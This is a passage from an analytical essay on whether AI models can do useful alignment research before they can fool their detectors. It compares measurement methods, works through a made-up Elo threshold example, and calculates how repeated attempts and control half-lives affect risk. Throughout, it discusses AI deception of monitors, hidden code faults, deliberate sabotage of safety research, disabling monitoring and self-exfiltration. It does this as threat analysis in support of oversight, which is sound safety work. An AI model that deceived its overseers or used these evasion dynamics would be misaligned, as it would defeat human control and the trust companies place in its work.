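The plot is useful only if models of equal general capability are about equally good at deceiving. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth says that treating capability as one-dimensional is an obvious oversimplification, though he accepts it in a toy model. The results in *DecepEval* suggest he is right to be cautious. When its prompts encouraged deception, more capable models deceived slightly more in coding tasks, the opposite of the trend in tool use. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar deception rates despite different capability scores. If deceptive skill also depends on a model's family, a single line through all the models will be wrong for most of them.

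School tests have had the same problem. The National Research Council describes a study that used a North Carolina test to predict results on a national one. The predictions were good for the state as a whole, but the researchers had to adjust them by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so the link wasn't suitable for predicting individual students' scores. A company deciding whether to use a new model likewise needs a prediction for that model, not for models on average.

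Links can also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the state tests rose somewhat more than scores on the national test, probably because teachers had started to teach what the state tests covered. Similarly, AI developers train their models on some skills much more than others. A sudden push to train models for research could raise research scores at a given level of general capability without changing deceptive skill.

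Researchers could test the method by fitting the lines to older models and predicting the results of newer ones. The method would fail the test if the errors were much larger than chance could explain, or if all of one developer's models fell on the same side of the line.

### Using people as the yardstick

A third approach is to compare the model with people at both skills. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose scales on which the level of a task depends on how many people could do it:

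level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would succeed)

If the base B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. Romero and colleagues started from published human results on school and reasoning tests. The test-takers aren't typical of the world's population, so the researchers described them to a language model and had it estimate how everyone else would do. They conclude that, relative to people, current AI systems are stronger in knowledge than in other abilities. We need this kind of comparison between different skills, but their tests don't cover deception.

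To put deceptive skill on this scale, researchers would need many people to play the deceiver against the same detector as the model. Suppose one person in 100 fools the detector at least as often as the model does, and one person in 10,000 does research at least as well as the model. If each level is ten times as rare as the one below it, the model is at level 2 for deception and level 4 for research. These levels come from ranks, so they don't depend on the zero or unit of the original scores.

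The comparison between the two skills depends on which people the model is measured against. Almost everyone has practised lying, but very few people have trained in machine learning. A model with modest research skills would be exceptional in the whole population but ordinary among people who publish at NeurIPS. The whole-population scale therefore makes research look further ahead of deception than a scale based on experts would. Romero and colleagues tested their method by predicting a whole sample's results from part of it, and the errors were low for their best prompts. They couldn't test the final step, from sample to world population, in the same way because nobody has given these tests to a sample of the whole world.

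A model that deceives better than most people may also still be unable to fool its overseers. A strong monitor might catch even the best human liars 95% of the time. Comparing models with humans does let companies use what they know about dishonest employees, but that knowledge doesn't cover a deceiver that can make a thousand copies of itself.

We should reject a conclusion from this method if it reverses when researchers replace volunteers with professional investigators and scientists, or replace a human detector with a probe. If different groups of people take the two tests, researchers can only match one group's results to the other's. The National Research Council calls this *moderation* and says it supports only very general comparisons.

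### Treating detectors and research tasks as one test

The most ambitious method treats every detector and every research task as a question in a single test, which a model passes by fooling the detector or completing the task. Item response theory, the family of methods behind Rasch's work and Epoch's index, then puts the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties on the same scale, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains.

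Suppose a research task has a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 2, while a detector has a difficulty of 4.5 and a slope of 0.5. By Epoch's formula, a model then needs these abilities:

| Chance of success | Ability needed for the research task | Ability needed to fool the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 8.9 |

The research task is slightly easier than fooling the detector at a 50% success rate, but fooling the detector is much easier at a 10% success rate. Companies would probably want models that are reliable at research, but would worry about deception even if it works only occasionally. If they require 90% success at research and can't accept 10% success at deception, models reach the deception threshold at an ability of 0.1 and the research threshold at 5.1.

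Deceivers sometimes win by luck, as when a visitor at the science festival guessed wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a version of the formula with a minimum chance of success, which would account for such wins.

The method's main assumption is that one ability determines success at both research and deception. The National Research Council says that the method applies only when all the questions assess the same material. This condition is hard to meet even for school tests. When Virginia changed its achievement tests in 1997, 596 students' scores on the old and new mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81, which still left real differences between the two sets of scores. In some other subjects, the old and new tests differed too much in content to link their scores usefully. Research and deception presumably have much less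 in common than two mathematics tests.

If one model is better at research and another is better at fooling the same detectors, and luck can't explain the difference, giving each model a single ability doesn't fit the results. There is already a hint of this in *Hoodwinked*, where GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures of deception, although GPT-4 is generally the more capable model. Researchers could instead give each model two abilities, using the multidimensional version of the theory that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes. But detector difficulty would then be on one scale and research task difficulty on another, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit, which would bring back the original problem.

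### An invented example of a threshold

Plotting both skills against general capability is the easiest method to work through with numbers. Let g be the deceiver's general capability and h the detector's. Suppose measurements have given these two lines:

- deception rating = 1.2 × (g − 1400)
- detection rating = (h − 1400) + 150

Deceivers gain more from general capability than detectors do, but the rules give detectors a 150-point advantage when both players are at 1400. Suppose also that models can do useful research once g reaches 1500. The company doesn't trust its newest model to check itself, so the detector is an older model that lags behind by L points, and h = g − L. The rating gap is then:

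gap = 0.2 × (g − 1400) + L − 150

The deceiver has even odds when the gap is 0:

| Detector's lag | Capability at which the deceiver has even odds | Deceiver's chance of winning at g = 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1650 | 46% |
| 130 | 1500 | 50% |
| 200 | 1150 | 60% |

With a lag of 100, models can do useful research before they can deceive successfully, because they reach 1500 before 1650. With a lag of 200, successful deception comes first, at 1150.

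The last column shows that little has changed despite the reversal. When models become useful for research, the deceiver wins 46% of the time in one case and 60% in the other. The threshold moves by 500 points because the two lines are almost parallel, so a small change in their heights moves their crossing point a lot. A company in the first case could truthfully say that useful research comes before successful deception, even though its models fooled the detector almost half the time.

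The choice of success rate matters even more than the lag. With a lag of 100, a deceiver needs a general capability of about 5640 to win 99% of the time, but only about −900, far below any real model, to win 5% of the time. So with the same models and detectors, deception might come long before or long after useful research, depending on the success rate we choose. The deceiver's chance of winning when models first become useful is more informative than the capability at which the lines cross.

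There may be no threshold. If both slopes are 1, the gap is always L − 150, so the deceiver wins 43% of the time with a lag of 100, or 57% with a lag of 200, however capable the models become. If the deceivers' slope is 0.8 and the lag is 200, deceivers have the advantage below 1650 and detectors have it above. In that case, more capable models would be easier to oversee, provided the lag stayed the same.

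### The argument that useful research comes first

The optimistic argument assumes that models can do useful research at some level of general capability, and that the best available detector still catches them often enough at that level. It also assumes that the slopes researchers have measured hold up to that level, and that the games are similar enough to real oversight for their results to apply. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 forum discussion of Leike's proposal, one commenter guessed that superhuman models would do useful alignment work for five to ten years or more before they were able to deceive.

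Nobody knows how capable a model has to be for the research to be useful. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over nearly all safety research and strategy to AI systems. It recommends doing this when they are only slightly above the minimum capability required, because weaker systems are less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee. But the essay says we don't know exactly which skills this minimum includes. For example, it isn't clear whether the systems would have to learn as well as top human experts do.

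The minimum is probably lower for some kinds of research than for others. Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and suggests having AI do a great deal of it first to help automate the rest safely. Useful research could then start sooner, but the hardest work would come when models were more capable and perhaps better at deceiving.

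In the invented example with a lag of 100, raising the standard from 1500 to 2000 raises the deceiver's win rate when models reach it from 46% to 60%. If the deceivers' slope is also 1.5 instead of 1.2, the win rate is 81%. The measured slopes come from 14 models, none of which was a reasoning model, and reasoning models were the best impostors in *Among Us*. So a forecast that assumes these slopes continue is least reliable for the models that companies now want to use for research.

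The best support for the optimistic argument is that overseers can choose the rules. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which detectors start with an advantage and gain more from extra capability than deceivers do. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce logs, written reasoning and activations that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. If such measures added another 400 points to the detectors' ratings, the deceiver in the example would win about 8% of the time at 1500 instead of 46%.

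Whether an 8% success rate is low enough depends on what the model could do with a success. The argument therefore needs a specific limit, which the phrase "often enough" doesn't give.

The games' resemblance to the oversight of research is also doubtful. In Backdoor Code, a hidden fault only had to pass automated tests, and Engels and colleagues say people would often find it obvious. Real attackers can spread an attack across several files, so they could do better than the deceivers in the game, but real reviewers might also do better than the models that played the detectors.

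For research proposals, the comparison depends heavily on how long reviewers have. In the 2022 discussion, one participant argued that fooling people is clearly easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but expected good work to become easier quite quickly when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. Another participant replied that far more proposals look good than are good, so selecting for what looks good mostly produces bad proposals. They were partly disagreeing about the strength of the detector, since a longer review is a stronger opponent.

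### The argument that successful deception comes first

The pessimistic argument is that a company that doesn't trust its newest model has to check it with older models, people or simpler tools, and automation may make these checkers fall further behind. Chan and colleagues explain that automated researchers could produce more code and experiments than anyone can review, while the company employs fewer people and those people lose their detailed knowledge of the work. In the invented example, if the checkers lag by more than 130 points, the deceiver reaches even odds of fooling them before it can do useful research.

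But a company has some control over the lag. It can train better detectors before it uses a new model, or wait until it has them. AI research could speed this up, and Carlsmith expects that AI systems will be able to help improve the countermeasures against them. In the example, reducing the lag by 50 points moves the point of even odds from 1650 to 1900. The benefit comes too late if models can already deceive when they first become useful. Carlsmith also warns that power-seeking models might deliberately do bad safety research while doing good work on making AI more capable, so that detectors would improve more slowly but deceivers would not.

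Models might also be naturally better at deceiving than at research. A contributor to *A minimal viable product for alignment* suggested that AI systems may have a comparative disadvantage at alignment research relative to causing trouble. Research needs sound judgement over months, which the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked, while a lie may only have to pass one inspection. But a model that pretends to share its developers' goals also has to keep up the deception over time. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, its chance of passing all ten is about 35%.

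It's hard to use the current behaviour of models to decide between the two arguments. Another contributor pointed out that successful deception leaves no signs, so a lack of signs is weak evidence that models aren't deceptive. Others replied that models will probably be bad at deception before they are good at it, so we should expect to catch some clumsy attempts first. That reply is reasonable if models improve gradually and try to deceive while they are still bad at it, but a model that waited until it was likely to succeed would give less warning.

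Chan and colleagues propose that companies track attempts by AI systems to subvert their work and review how well their past oversight performed. Suppose a company re-examines a random sample of work it approved a year ago, using much better detectors than it had then. A rising share of work with deliberate hidden faults would support the pessimistic argument. If the share stayed near zero while models became more useful, that would support the optimistic argument, although the new detectors could have missed some faults.

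### What repeated attempts change

The pessimistic argument is much stronger if a model can try again. A deceiver with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts:

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

Going from 5% to 40% is a gain of about 440 Elo points. Someone who looked only at the rating would badly underestimate this deceiver. Even a 0.1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 1,000 attempts, and a widely used model could have that many opportunities in a day.

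The calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs the deceiver nothing. In practice, overseers may notice it and switch the model off. The table shows what happens if each attempt has a 5% chance of success and overseers stop the model as soon as they notice a failure:

| Share of failures that overseers notice | Chance of success within ten attempts | Chance of success with no limit on attempts |
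|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 27% | 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If overseers notice every failure, the model gets only one attempt, so its chance of success is back to 5%. If they notice half of the failures, its chance is about 10% however long it continues. A detector can therefore be valuable even if it misses many attempts, as long as the company acts on the ones it catches. The top row describes a company that merely blocks each bad action and lets the model continue.

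Stopping one copy of a model isn't enough if other copies continue, so the company has to treat a failure by one copy as a reason to suspect them all. But if the detector wrongly flags 3% of honest work, shutting everything down after each flag would also end nearly all the useful research.

The attempts also may not be independent. Suppose a detector has a blind spot that 5% of models can exploit every time, and it always catches the other 95%. The average success rate is still 5%, but a model that fails once will fail ten times, so repetition adds nothing. A model that learns from unnoticed failures, however, could improve with each attempt, which would raise its chance over ten attempts above 40%.

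How many attempts a company can tolerate depends on what one success achieves. If a model fools a reviewer about a single experiment, the company may waste a month and find the error later. If it disables the monitoring system or copies itself to computers outside the company's control, there may be no later check. For failures that permanently end human control, Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%:

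half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of failure on each occasion and τ is the time between occasions. If p is 5%, the half-life is about 13.5 occasions, which is a little over a year if the occasions are monthly and more than 13 years if they are yearly. A company can therefore reduce its risk by giving models fewer chances to do irreversible damage, even if it can't improve its detectors.
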